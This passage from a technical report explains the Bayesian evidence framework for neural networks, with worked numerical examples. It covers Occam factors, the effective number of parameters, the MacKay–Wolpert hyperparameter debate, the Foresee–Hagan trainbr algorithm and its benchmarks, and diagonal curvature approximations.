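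$$P(D\mid\mathcal H)\;\approx\;\underbrace{P(D\mid w_{MP},\mathcal H)}_{\text{best-fit likelihood}}\;\times\;\underbrace{P(w_{MP}\mid\mathcal H)\,\sigma_{w\mid D}}_{\text{Occam factor}},$$

where $\sigma_{w\mid D}$ is the width of the posterior. If the prior is spread evenly over a range $\sigma_w$, its height is $1/\sigma_w$ and the Occam factor is a ratio of widths, $\sigma_{w\mid D}/\sigma_w$. A weight that could have been anywhere in a range of 100, and that the data narrow to a range of 1, has an Occam factor of 0.01. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, describes such a model as a set of exclusive submodels, here a hundred, of which only one survives the data.

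In the one-weight network from the earlier sections, with output $w^2$, target 1.5 and $\alpha=\beta=1$, the prior is Gaussian, so the Occam factor depends on the peak's distance from zero as well as on the ratio of posterior to prior width. At $w=1$ the likelihood is 0.352. The prior has standard deviation 1 and the posterior, by the exact Hessian, has standard deviation 0.5, so the ratio of widths is 0.5. The prior density at $w=1$ is $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ times its value at $w=0$, which makes the Occam factor for this peak 0.30. Including the identical peak at $w=-1$ doubles the factor to 0.607, and the evidence is $0.352\times0.607\approx0.214$. Numerical integration gives 0.215.

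Such close agreement is lucky, because the posterior is far from Gaussian. Including the next term in the expansion behind the Laplace approximation would raise the estimate by more than a third.

### Why flexibility has a cost without a penalty term

The evidence penalizes flexible models, even though its definition contains no explicit term for complexity. A model's probabilities over all possible data sets must add up to one, so a model that can produce many different data sets must assign less probability to each.

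We can illustrate this by comparing the one-weight network with a model that has no weights, always outputs 0 and has the same noise. If the target is 1.5, the evidence is 0.215 for the network and 0.130 for the model without weights. If the target is 0, both can fit it perfectly, with a best-fit likelihood of 0.399. The evidence for the model without weights is also 0.399, but the network's is only 0.278, because some of its probability is on larger targets.

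MacKay's 2003 chapter compares two rules that both give the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One is "add 4" and the other is a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. If the first number and the step can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, exactly one of the 10,201 combinations gives the sequence, so the probability of the data is about 0.00010. If each coefficient of the cubic can be a fraction with a numerator in that range and a denominator from 1 to 50, only 32 of about 13 trillion combinations give the sequence, a probability of $2.5\times10^{-12}$. Even if both rules are considered equally probable beforehand, the odds favour the simple rule by about forty million to one. The exact odds depend on the assumed ranges, as MacKay admits, but the direction of the effect does not.

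The more flexible model has the higher evidence when the data require its flexibility. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, computed the probabilities that several classifiers assign to the possible data sets of a toy problem. When the two classes had very unequal numbers of examples, full logistic regression gave the data a higher probability than the simpler models did, because only it had a bias term to represent the imbalance. A simpler model did well on data whose class boundary depended on only one input.

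A related result is that if one candidate model is true, its log evidence, averaged over the data sets it would generate, is higher than that of any other fixed model. MacKay illustrated this with points generated from a three-coefficient Hermite function (a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve). The Hermite model had a log evidence of 42.2 and its closest rival 27.1, so the Hermite model's evidence was over a million times greater. He also proposed using this result to test software. If a program repeatedly gives the wrong model higher evidence on data simulated from a known model, it is computing the evidence incorrectly.

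### Several weights

With $k$ weights, the width becomes a volume. Under the Laplace approximation the posterior volume is $(2\pi)^{k/2}\det^{-1/2}A$, and the Occam factor is that volume times the height of the prior at the peak. Inserting the Gaussian prior and noise gives the log evidence:

$$\log P(D\mid\alpha,\beta)\approx-\beta E_D-\alpha E_W-\tfrac12\log\det A+\tfrac k2\log\alpha+\tfrac N2\log\beta-\tfrac N2\log2\pi,$$

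with $E_D$ and $E_W$ taken at $w_{MP}$.

The determinant is easier to interpret one direction at a time. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of the data curvature $\beta J^{\top}J$, meaning its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in the space of weights. The eigenvalues of $A$ are then $\lambda_i+\alpha$, and

$$-\tfrac12\log\det A+\tfrac k2\log\alpha=-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^k\log\frac{\lambda_i+\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

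The prior standard deviation in every direction is $1/\sqrt\alpha$, and the posterior standard deviation in direction $i$ is $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i+\alpha}$. Each term in the sum is therefore the logarithm of a ratio of these two widths, as with one weight.

This example has four directions, with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, and uses $\alpha=1$. The penalties are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and we sum the fourth column in the next part of the argument.

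| Eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ | Posterior width ÷ prior width | Cost in nats | $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.302 | 1.20 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.021 (product) | 3.86 (sum) | 2.41 (sum) |

The posterior occupies about 2% of the prior volume, which lowers the log evidence by 3.86 nats. Nearly all of this reduction comes from directions in which the data made the posterior narrower than the prior. The last direction contributes almost nothing, because its posterior is about as wide as its prior.

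The Occam factor therefore does not penalize every added weight. MacKay fitted the same 37 points with polynomials and with sets of evenly spaced bumps. Beyond a certain degree, each further polynomial term lowered the evidence slightly because it let the curve take new shapes. But adding bumps beyond about 40 did not lower the evidence, because when smooth bumps are already close together, extra ones between them add hardly any new curves.

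The formula covers a single peak, but a network has many identical peaks, so MacKay multiplies the evidence by the number of equivalent copies. This correction adds 16.1 nats to the log evidence of a network with eight tanh hidden units and 5.9 nats to that of a network with four. Omitting it would bias a comparison between them by about 10 nats. The correction is valid only if the peaks do not overlap.

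### Counting the weights that the data determine

Maximising the log evidence over $\alpha$ requires its derivative. The most probable weights move as $\alpha$ changes, but the slope of $M$ is zero there, so to first order this movement does not change $M(w_{MP})$. The derivative of $\log\det A$ with respect to $\alpha$ is the trace of $A^{-1}$, the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals $\sum_i1/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$. Setting the whole derivative to zero gives

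$$-E_W-\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}A^{-1}+\frac{k}{2\alpha}=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad2\alpha E_W=k-\alpha\operatorname{Tr}A^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the effective number of parameters:

$$\gamma=k-\alpha\operatorname{Tr}A^{-1}=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

A direction counts as nearly 1 weight if almost all of its curvature comes from the data, and as nearly 0 if almost all of it comes from the prior. The four directions in the table together count as 2.41 weights. In a linear model, weight decay multiplies the least-squares estimate in direction $i$ by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$, so $\gamma$ is also the sum of these shrinkage factors.

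The derivative with respect to $\beta$ works the same way. Each $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $\beta$, so the derivative of $\log\det A$ is $\gamma/\beta$, and the condition for a maximum is $2\beta E_D=N-\gamma$. Together the two conditions give the update rules

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{2E_W},\qquad\beta=\frac{N-\gamma}{2E_D}.$$

The first rule sets the prior variance $1/\alpha$ to the sum of the squared weights, $2E_W$, divided by $\gamma$. Dividing by $k$ would make the variance too small, because weight decay has pushed the other $k-\gamma$ weights close to zero and they add almost nothing to the sum. In the second rule, $2E_D$ is the sum of the squared residuals. Each weight that the data determine also fits some of the noise, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors. With 100 examples, $\gamma=20$ and squared residuals adding up to 80, the rule divides by $100-20$ and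 estimates a noise variance of 1, whereas dividing by 100 would give 0.8.

Dividing by $N-1$ to estimate a standard deviation is a special case, in which the mean is the one well-determined parameter. Subtracting $k$ instead of $\gamma$ would make no sense for a network with more weights than examples, because $N-k$ would be negative. With the Gauss–Newton matrix, $N-\gamma$ is always positive, because at most $N$ eigenvalues are nonzero and each contributes less than 1 to $\gamma$.

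Adding the two conditions gives $M=N/2$ at the maximum, an easy check on a finished run. MacKay also gives approximate error bars, $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$ for $\log\alpha$ and $\sqrt{2/(N-\gamma)}$ for $\log\beta$. In his 37-point example, the best $\alpha$ was 2.5, with an interval of one standard deviation from 1.3 to 5.0. The same widths supply the remaining step in the evidence for a whole model:

$$P(D\mid\mathcal H)\approx P(D\mid\hat\alpha,\hat\beta,\mathcal H)\;P(\log\hat\alpha,\log\hat\beta\mid\mathcal H)\;2\pi\sqrt{\frac{2}{\gamma}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N-\gamma}},$$

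where the hats mark the values at the maximum. The last factors play the part of an Occam factor for the two constants. If every candidate model has the same two constants with the same prior, that prior cancels in the comparison.

The values of $E_W$, $E_D$ and $\gamma$ depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the update rules have to alternate with further training, as they do in the Foresee–Hagan algorithm. The derivation also ignores the change in a network's Jacobian as the weights move. A classifier has no $\beta$, so only the first rule applies. If different groups of weights have their own prior precisions, each group has its own $\gamma$ and its own update.

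Finding where a derivative is zero doesn't prove that repeated substitution will reach that point. Li, Mao and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the procedure was effective but had remained mainly a heuristic. They justified it mathematically and related it to the EM algorithm, a standard method that alternates between averaging over unknown quantities and re-estimating constants. The condition for $\alpha$ can be rearranged into the EM update, $\alpha=k/(2E_W+\operatorname{Tr}A^{-1})$, whose denominator is the average of the summed squared weights over the Gaussian posterior.

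### Errors in a sum and errors in a product

In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay found that the Gauss–Newton approximation was accurate enough for computing $\gamma$ but not the evidence. The evidence depends on the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, while $\gamma$ depends on a sum over them.

Suppose $\alpha=0.001$ and the approximation turns an eigenvalue of 0.01 into 0.1. The corresponding term in $\gamma$ rises from 0.91 to 0.99. The log evidence falls by $\tfrac12\log(0.101/0.011)\approx1.1$, so the evidence is about three times too small. If 50 directions have this error, $\gamma$ rises from 45 to 50 and the next $\alpha$ is about 9% too high, assuming the weights stay the same. The log evidence is then 55 nats too low, which is enough to overturn any of the comparisons above.

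Each term in $\gamma$ levels off at 1. Once an eigenvalue is well above $\alpha$, doubling it hardly changes $\gamma$ but still lowers the log evidence by about 0.35. Gauss–Newton is most likely to make large relative errors in the small eigenvalues. If dropping the residual term causes an absolute error of 0.09, that error is 0.09% of an eigenvalue of 100 but nine times an eigenvalue of 0.01.

In the one-weight network, replacing the exact curvature of 4 with the Gauss–Newton value of 5 lowers the evidence from 0.214 to 0.191 but raises $\gamma$ only from 0.75 to 0.80. The 11% error in the evidence is harmless for one weight, but with a hundred weights and the same error in each direction, it would compound to a factor of about 70,000.

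If training stops early, the exact Hessian of the data error may have a negative eigenvalue, whose contribution to $\gamma$ can be negative or greater than 1. Neither makes sense in a count of parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps every contribution between 0 and 1, so it is a reasonable choice for setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$, even though it is a poor choice for ranking networks.

The update rules also save computation because they need only the trace of $A^{-1}$ and no determinant. MacKay cites a method by John Skilling that estimates this trace statistically in time proportional to $k^2$.

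### Maximise over the constants, or integrate them out first?

A strictly Bayesian calculation gives $\alpha$ and $\beta$ a prior and integrates over all the unknowns, rather than selecting a best $\alpha$. The full integral cannot be computed exactly for a network, so some part of it must be approximated, and in the early 1990s researchers disagreed about which part.

MacKay integrates over the weights, maximises over the constants and then keeps those constants fixed. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, or Type II maximum likelihood. According to Titterington, Buntine and Weigend instead integrate out $\alpha$ and fit a Gaussian at the peak of the resulting posterior over the weights alone. David Wolpert defended integrating out $\alpha$ first and attacked MacKay's procedure. MacKay replied to both in *Hyperparameters* (1996).

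The two methods differ by a single symbol. With a prior that is flat in $\log\alpha$, integrating $\alpha$ out of the weights' prior gives

$$P(w)\propto\int_0^\infty\alpha^{k/2}e^{-\alpha E_W}\,\frac{d\alpha}{\alpha}\propto E_W^{-k/2}.$$

The gradient of $-\log P(w)$ equals that of weight decay with strength $\alpha_{\text{eff}}=k/(2E_W)$, whereas the evidence rule sets $\alpha=\gamma/(2E_W)$. Integrating over $\alpha$ first therefore counts all $k$ weights, including those that the data do not constrain.

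In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* (1993), Wolpert starts from the fact that this integral is exact. Its closed form holds for every data set, whereas the evidence procedure needs a new numerical search for each one. MacKay agrees and lists this as an advantage of the rival method.

Wolpert next considers where the exact posterior peaks. If the noise level is known and $\alpha$ has MacKay's flat prior, the peak is at $w=0$ whatever the data, because the prior on $w$, once $\alpha$ is integrated out, grows without limit there. Wolpert calls this answer silly and blames the flat prior, which cannot be normalised, but capping $\alpha$ at a large value would still leave the peak very near zero. Since zero is the correct peak under the stated assumptions, he concludes that the evidence procedure's estimate is "in toto, approximation error".

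The conclusion follows only if one should look for the peak of the posterior, and MacKay denies this. In many dimensions, the density can be highest where there is almost no probability, because the region around the peak has little volume. A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has a density at its centre about $10^{217}$ times the density at the distance where nearly all its probability lies. Integrating over $\alpha$ mixes Gaussians of many widths, and the narrowest ones dominate the peak of the mixture even if they hold very little of its probability.

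His example is a batch of widgets, each with a property drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance $1/\alpha$. Measurements of four widgets, with noise of variance 1, give 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The mean square of these readings is 9.04. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 8.04, so the evidence is highest at $\alpha=1/8.04\approx0.124$. The four estimates are then 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, each with an error bar of 0.9. Integrating over $\alpha$ first gives $\alpha_{\text{eff}}=0.145$ and nearly the same estimates.

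Adding four widgets that nobody has measured changes nothing under the evidence procedure, since each adds zero to $\gamma$. But $k$ doubles to 8, and $\alpha_{\text{eff}}$ at the highest peak of the integrated posterior jumps to 79.2. The estimates for the measured widgets shrink to 0.040, −0.040, 0.035 and −0.035, with error bars of 0.11, although the readings were around 3 in magnitude. An optimiser might instead stop at a lower peak, where the estimates are about ±2.1 and ±1.9, which are still too close to zero. The example is realistic, because networks commonly have many weights that the data leave undetermined.

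Wolpert also objects to MacKay's claim that the data can be used to compare priors. He replies that the real prior is the integral over $\alpha$, which somebody chose before seeing any data, and that a single Gaussian with a fitted $\alpha$ is only a data-dependent approximation to it. He proves that this approximation is never exact unless $\alpha$ was known from the start. The two disagree less here than the tone suggests. MacKay had already said in 1992 that the whole ensemble of priors is the true prior, and that using only the most probable $\alpha$ approximates integrating over it.

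A more practical complaint is that nobody had checked when the approximation holds. Wolpert shows that it holds if the posterior over the constants has a sharp peak, the posterior over the weights changes slowly across that peak, and values of the constants far from the peak contribute almost nothing for any setting of the weights. He shows that the last condition requires $k/(2E_W)$ to lie within the evidence peak for every setting of the weights with non-negligible posterior density. At the most probable weights, $k/(2E_W)$ exceeds the fitted $\alpha$ by a factor of $k/\gamma$, so the condition can easily fail there.

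The condition holds much better for typical draws from the posterior. MacKay proves that $k$ divided by the posterior average of the summed squared weights equals the fitted $\alpha$ exactly. With eight widgets, the squares of the most probable values sum to about 29, but the posterior average of the sum is about 64, half of it from the unmeasured widgets. Dividing 8 by this average gives the fitted $\alpha$ of about 0.124. The condition therefore fails mainly at the peak, where there is little probability. Predictions average over the whole posterior, so MacKay has the stronger argument about which Gaussian to use, though Wolpert was right that the procedure needed a justification.

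MacKay supplied one for linear models with Gaussian noise. If the evidence has one sharp maximum, the mean and standard deviation of almost any prediction are wrong by about $1/\sqrt\gamma$ of that standard deviation. The exception is a prediction that depends on the weights in proportion to their most probable values. Its variance comes out too small because changing $\alpha$ moves all the weights up or down together. MacKay gives a correction for this case. He suggests that $\gamma\approx3$ is often enough, and he expects the result to carry over to networks but does not prove it.

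His analysis is also less one-sided when the noise level is unknown, because integrating out $\beta$ biases the model towards fitting the data too closely, which opposes the bias from integrating out $\alpha$. The two biases cancel if $\gamma/k=N/(N+k)$, for instance with 100 examples, 100 weights and $\gamma=50$, but there is no reason a real network should satisfy this equation.

Maximising the evidence fails when the data are too noisy. If the four widget readings had a mean square below 1, less than the noise alone would produce on average, the evidence would keep rising as $\alpha$ grew, so maximising it would set every estimate to zero with no uncertainty. The evidence can also have several maxima when the model fits the data badly. In such cases MacKay recommends keeping $\alpha$ as an explicit variable and integrating over it after the weights.

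## The Foresee–Hagan training algorithm

Updates to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must alternate with further training, and retraining the network from scratch after each update would be slow. Foresee and Hagan, in *Gauss-Newton approximation to Bayesian learning* (1997), avoid this by updating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after every step of the Levenberg–Marquardt optimiser. The optimiser already computes $J^{\top}J$ to calculate each step, so the evidence updates add little computation.

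### The damped step

The Gauss–Newton method minimises squared error by repeatedly solving the linearised problem. With $e$ the vector of residuals, it moves the weights by $(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}e$. This can fail if $J^{\top}J$ has no inverse, which is always so with more weights than targets, or if the step is so long that the linearised network no longer resembles the real one. Levenberg–Marquardt adds a damping constant $\mu$ to the diagonal:

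$$\Delta w=(J^{\top}J+\mu I)^{-1}J^{\top}e.$$

If $\mu$ is close to zero, this is the Gauss–Newton step. If $\mu$ is large, it is roughly $J^{\top}e/\mu$, a short step straight downhill.

The optimiser sets $\mu$ by trial. *Neural Network Design*, by Hagan, Demuth and colleagues, describes a version in which $\mu$ might start at 0.01. If a step fails to lower the error, the program discards it, multiplies $\mu$ by 10 and tries again from the same weights. Otherwise it keeps the step and divides $\mu$ by 10. Raising $\mu$ shortens the step, and a short enough downhill step always lowers the error unless the slope is already zero.

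For the full objective $M$, which includes weight decay, the step becomes

$$\Delta w=(A+\mu I)^{-1}(\beta J^{\top}e-\alpha w).$$

Damping is added to the diagonal of the matrix, like the prior precision, but it does not appear in the gradient. It therefore changes the steps taken to reach a minimum without moving the minimum. Because damping is not part of the prior on the weights, it has to be left out of $A$ when computing $\gamma$.

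The one-weight network with output $w^2$ and a hundred targets averaging 1.5 shows why damping matters. Training starts at $w=0.1$, with $\alpha=\beta=1$. The output is nearly flat there, so $A$ is only 5, while the downhill slope is 29.7. An undamped step would move the weight to 6.04, where the output is 36. Steps with $\mu$ at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 all overshoot and raise $M$. At $\mu=100$ the weight moves to 0.38 and $M$ falls from 111 to 92. These values of $M$ leave out the scatter of the targets around their mean, which no weight can remove. The next accepted step reaches 1.03, close to the minimum at 1.22.

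To compute $J$, Hagan and colleagues send a separate signal back through the network for each output of each training example, and each signal yields one row. Ordinary backpropagation returns only the gradient of the summed error, a single vector that does not determine the individual rows of $J$.

### The loop

The algorithm runs as follows, in this report's notation.

1. Choose starting weights and starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Foresee and Hagan use $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$.
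2. Take one Levenberg–Marquardt step on $M$.
3. Compute $\gamma=k-\alpha\operatorname{Tr}A^{-1}$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix.
4. Set $\alpha=\gamma/(2E_W)$ and $\beta=(N-\gamma)/(2E_D)$.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the weights, $\gamma$ and the two constants have settled.

Foresee and Hagan (1997) omit the factor of one half in $E_D$ and $E_W$, so their $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are half the values used here. Their Hessian, $2\beta J^{\top}J+2\alpha I$, equals $A$, and the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is unchanged. The update rules look identical in both conventions, so the difference is easy to miss. They also write $N$ for the number of weights and $n$ for the number of targets.

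For one update by hand, take the four directions from the previous section, with $\gamma=2.41$, and suppose that $N=20$, $E_W=1$ and $E_D=8$. Then

$$\alpha=\frac{2.41}{2}\approx1.20,\qquad\beta=\frac{20-2.41}{16}\approx1.10.$$

If both constants were previously 1 and the weights did not change, the next $\gamma$ would be 2.38 and the constants would hardly change again. Most of the iterations are needed to adjust the weights.

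The new constants give $M=1.10\times8+1.20\times1=10$, which is $N/2$. Step 4 produces $M=N/2$ whatever the weights, so this result is not evidence of convergence. The check from the previous section is informative only if $M$ stays at $N/2$ after the weights change again.

Foresee and Hagan do not prove that the loop converges. Each update to the constants changes the objective, so the minimum moves while the optimiser is approaching it. They argue that if the steps generally head towards the next minimum, the estimates of the constants become more precise until the objective stops changing.

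Hagan and colleagues' later version starts with $\gamma=k$ and computes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from it. If there are more weights than targets, $N-k$ is negative, which makes the first $\beta$ negative, so a program has to override that value. Starting from $\alpha=0$ causes a related problem because $A$ then has no inverse.

### What a practitioner reads from γ

Hagan's *Learning and Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks* uses the effective number of parameters, $\gamma$, to check whether a network is large enough. If $\gamma$ is very close to $k$, the network is using nearly all its weights and may be too small, so the user adds hidden units and retrains. If $\gamma$ is the same after retraining, the smaller network was large enough.

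In their 1997 paper, Foresee and Hagan tested this on an artificial curve and on three problems they called practical. The curve was a triangle wave, sampled at 100 points with noise of variance 0.01. The first practical problem was to predict the weight-to-height ratio of preschool boys from their age. The second was to predict the next value of the Mackey–Glass series from the current value and the one 17 steps earlier. This series is also artificial, since it comes from an equation with delayed feedback, and it behaves chaotically. The third was to predict yearly sunspot numbers from those of the two previous years, using the record from 1700 to 1988.

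The last column of the table gives the summed squared error on held-out points or, for the triangle wave, against the true curve.

| Problem | Hidden units | Weights $k$ | $\gamma$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle wave | 2 | 7 | 5.7 | 0.503 |
| | 4 | 13 | 9.8 | 0.108 |
| | 14 | 43 | 9.9 | 0.110 |
| Boys' ratios | 2 | 7 | 6.0 | 0.0095 |
| | 4 | 13 | 7.2 | 0.0124 |
| | 20 | 61 | 7.2 | 0.0124 |
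| Mackey–Glass | 4 | 17 | 16.7 | 0.0108 |
| | 7 | 29 | 22.1 | 0.0108 |
| | 12 | 49 | 21.6 | 0.0108 |
| Sunspots | 2 | 9 | 8.0 | 1.123 |
| | 4 | 17 | 12.5 | 1.187 |
| | 30 | 121 | 12.5 | 1.187 |

On the sunspots, going from 17 weights to 121 left $\gamma$ and the errors the same in every printed digit. On the triangle wave, the sum of the squared weights also stayed at 177 while the network gained thirty weights, so the surplus weights stayed close to zero. At least on these problems, a network that is larger than necessary takes more computing time but is no less accurate.

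The results are weaker evidence that the method finds the best network. The network with two hidden units had a lower held-out error than any network on the plateau for the boys' data, and a slightly lower one for the sunspots. I would not read much into the boys' result, because the held-out points were only a tenth of the data and happened to be easy to fit, with an error per point about a quarter of that on the training data. But the same caution applies to results that support the method. The tables also compare only networks of different sizes trained with the same algorithm. The paper's only comparison with another method uses an unregularised network with six hidden units, which visibly overfits the triangle wave. The abstract's claim of "excellent generalization capabilities" needed a comparison with some other form of regularisation.

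### The algorithm in MATLAB and R

Most users encounter the algorithm as `trainbr`, a training function in MathWorks' MATLAB. According to MathWorks' *trainbr* page, damping starts at 0.005, training runs for up to 1,000 passes through the data, and validation-based stopping is off by default so that the constants have time to settle. In R, the *brnn* package (Perez Rodriguez and Gianola, 2025) provides Bayesian regularisation for feedforward networks.

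The Neural Network Toolbox's *Regularization* page includes a log of the training loop for a network with 20 hidden units and 61 weights, trained on 41 points from a sine wave with noise of variance 0.01.

| Pass | Sum of squared errors | Sum of squared weights | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273.8 | 21,460 | 61 |
| 40 | 0.256 | 1,164 | 22.1 |
| 80 | 0.318 | 465 | 17.8 |
| 120 | 0.380 | 123 | 11.7 |
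| 160 | 0.381 | 108 | 11.9 |

The training error is lowest after 40 passes. Over the next 80, it rises by half while $\gamma$ falls by almost half, as the growing prior precision removes flexibility that had let the network fit noise. Stopping at the lowest training error would therefore end training far too early. The final estimate of the noise variance is $0.381/(41-11.9)\approx0.013$, about one standard error above the true value of 0.01.

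The manual therefore advises waiting until $\gamma$ and both sums are steady. Training often ends with the message "Maximum MU reached", which usually indicates convergence rather than failure. Near a minimum, no trial step lowers the objective, so the program keeps raising the damping until it hits the limit. The inputs and targets should also lie roughly between −1 and 1, because a single prior precision for all the weights makes more sense when the variables have similar scales.

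In a similar example with 61 weights, Hagan and colleagues had chosen a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of 0.01 by hand, which gave a good fit. The algorithm produced a ratio of 0.0137, with $\gamma=5.2$.

MathWorks' *Transition Legacy Neural Network Code to dlnetwork Workflows* announces that a future release will remove the older network objects trained by `trainbr`, the MATLAB version of the algorithm, because they do not suit modern workflows. The replacement keeps a Levenberg–Marquardt optimiser, which MathWorks' *TrainingOptionsLM* recommends for regression networks with few weights, but this optimiser alone performs only the weight step of the loop.

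### The comparison with early stopping

Early stopping is the toolbox's default protection against overfitting. It sets aside some of the data as a validation set, monitors the error on that set during training, and returns the weights that gave the lowest validation error.

Early stopping is similar to weight decay, as Hagan and colleagues show for a linear network trained by plain gradient descent from small initial weights. In a direction where the data term has curvature $\lambda$, a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ of the distance to the unregularised optimum remains after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. Weight decay leaves a fraction $\alpha/(\lambda+\alpha)$. The two nearly agree if $\eta t=1/\alpha$ and both $\eta\lambda$ and $\lambda/\alpha$ are small, so training for longer acts like a weaker prior. With $\eta=0.01$, 100 steps and $\alpha=1$, the fractions are 0.905 and 0.909 for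 $\lambda=0.1$. For $\lambda=10$ they are 0.00003 and 0.09, so the equivalence fails in directions that the data determine well.

If early stopping and the evidence updates restrict the weights in a similar way, the practical difference is how the amount of restriction is chosen. Early stopping requires holding out some training data to choose it, while the evidence updates use every example. This difference should matter most when data are scarce.

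MathWorks' *Improve Shallow Neural Network Generalization and Avoid Overfitting* reports a comparison on seven data sets:

| Data set | Points | Early stopping | Bayesian regularisation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball position sensor | 67 | 0.12 | 0.0013 | 92 |
| Sine, 5% noise | 41 | 0.17 | 0.030 | 5.7 |
| Sine, 2% noise | 41 | 0.13 | 0.0063 | 21 |
| Engine sensor | 1,199 | 0.013 | 0.0026 | 5 |
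| Engine sensor, a quarter of the data | 300 | 0.019 | 0.0047 | 4 |
| Cholesterol | 264 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Cholesterol, half of the data | 132 | 0.14 | 0.093 | 1.5 |

The errors are mean squared errors on test data. Bayesian regularisation has the lower error in six comparisons and ties in one, and the large ratios are hard to attribute to chance. MathWorks also concludes that the advantage grows as the data set shrinks, but the table only partly supports this. The ratio rises when the cholesterol data are halved but falls when the engine data are cut to a quarter.

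The size of the advantage is also doubtful because the early-stopped networks fitted even a simple curve poorly. A sine wave of unit amplitude has a variance of 0.5, and they left a quarter to a third of that variance unexplained. The early-stopping runs used a different optimiser, scaled conjugate gradient, though MathWorks says that others gave similar results. It reports neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. The figures are also old, since the same table appears in the Neural Network Toolbox's *Summary and Discussion*, from an earlier manual. The table is decent evidence that the method suits small, smooth regression problems with little noise, but it doesn't show much about how the method would compare with a carefully tuned modern alternative.

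### Saturated outputs and large networks

MathWorks warns that `trainbr` does worse on classification than on regression because the approximate Hessian is less accurate when the output is saturated. An output is saturated when it is on the flat part of a sigmoid, close to 0 or 1, where changing the weights barely changes the output.

The Gauss–Newton approximation can be very inaccurate for a single sigmoid output trained with squared error. The second derivative of the error with respect to the sigmoid's input is the sum of two terms, and Gauss–Newton keeps only one of them. If the target is 1 and the output is 0.99, both terms are about 0.0001, so the approximation is about half the true value. If the network is confidently wrong, with an output of 0.01, the kept term is still about 0.0001, but the dropped term is about −0.0096, nearly a hundred times larger in magnitude and opposite in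 sign.

Much of this comes from using squared error for classification, the only loss `trainbr` accepts. With the usual classification loss, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix includes the loss's exact curvature with respect to the score, so that part involves no approximation. The warning therefore applies more to this implementation than to Gauss–Newton posteriors for classifiers in general.

The algorithm is also limited by network size. The matrix $A$ has $k^2$ entries, and solving for the step or inverting the matrix takes time proportional to $k^3$, so doubling the number of weights multiplies that time by eight. The Neural Network Toolbox's *Summary* (2005) found Levenberg–Marquardt the fastest algorithm on regression problems for networks with up to a few hundred weights, though its advantage shrank as networks grew. Hagan and colleagues put the usual limit at a few thousand weights.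 More memory raises this limit somewhat, since the matrix for 20,000 weights takes 3.2 gigabytes in double precision. A million weights would need 8 terabytes, so larger networks require a compressed form of the curvature.

Within that range, obtaining the posterior takes little extra computation. The program already needs the trace of $A^{-1}$ at every pass to compute $\gamma$, and at convergence $A^{-1}$ is the covariance matrix of the weights. However, `trainbr` returns the trained network and a training record, and its documentation lists no covariance among the outputs. In ordinary use, then, the Bayesian calculation chooses the weight decay, and predictions come from the most probable weights alone, with no error bars.

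## Curvature for networks with millions or billions of weights

For a network with a million weights, the precision matrix $A=\beta J^{\top}J+\alpha I$ has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it has $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, more than any computer can store.

The Bayesian calculation uses $A$ only to compute the variance $j^{\top}A^{-1}j$ of an output whose derivatives with respect to the weights are $j$, the trace of $A^{-1}$ for the effective number of parameters $\gamma$, and the determinant of $A$ for the evidence. Methods for large networks approximate these quantities, usually by ignoring some of the correlations between weights.

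### One number per weight

The most drastic simplification keeps only the diagonal of $A$. For a million weights, the diagonal takes up 4 megabytes, and inverting the matrix means taking a million reciprocals. MacKay rejected this form in 1992 because the posterior correlations between a network's weights are too strong to ignore.

The earlier network with output $w_1w_2$ shows the damage. Give it a hundred targets averaging 1.5, with $\alpha=\beta=1$. Both weights settle at about 1.22, and

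$$A=\begin{pmatrix}150&149\\149&150\end{pmatrix}.$$

The data determine the product of the two weights but not their individual values. Each weight has a true posterior variance of 0.50 under this matrix, while the diagonal form gives $1/150$, which is 75 times too small. In the direction where one weight grows and the other shrinks, the variance should equal the prior's value of 1, but the diagonal form makes it 150 times too small. The diagonal form also overestimates the variance of the output, giving 0.020 instead of 0.010, because it treats the errors in the two weights as independent when they cancel. If a thousand weights contributed equally to the output, its variance would be about a thousand times too large.

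The reciprocal of a diagonal entry of $A$ never exceeds the true variance of the corresponding weight, so the diagonal form never overestimates that variance. The product of the diagonal entries is never smaller than the determinant of $A$, which makes the Occam factor too severe. In the example, the diagonal form replaces a determinant of 299 with 22,500 and lowers the log evidence by 2.2 nats, even with only two weights.

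### Two small matrices per layer

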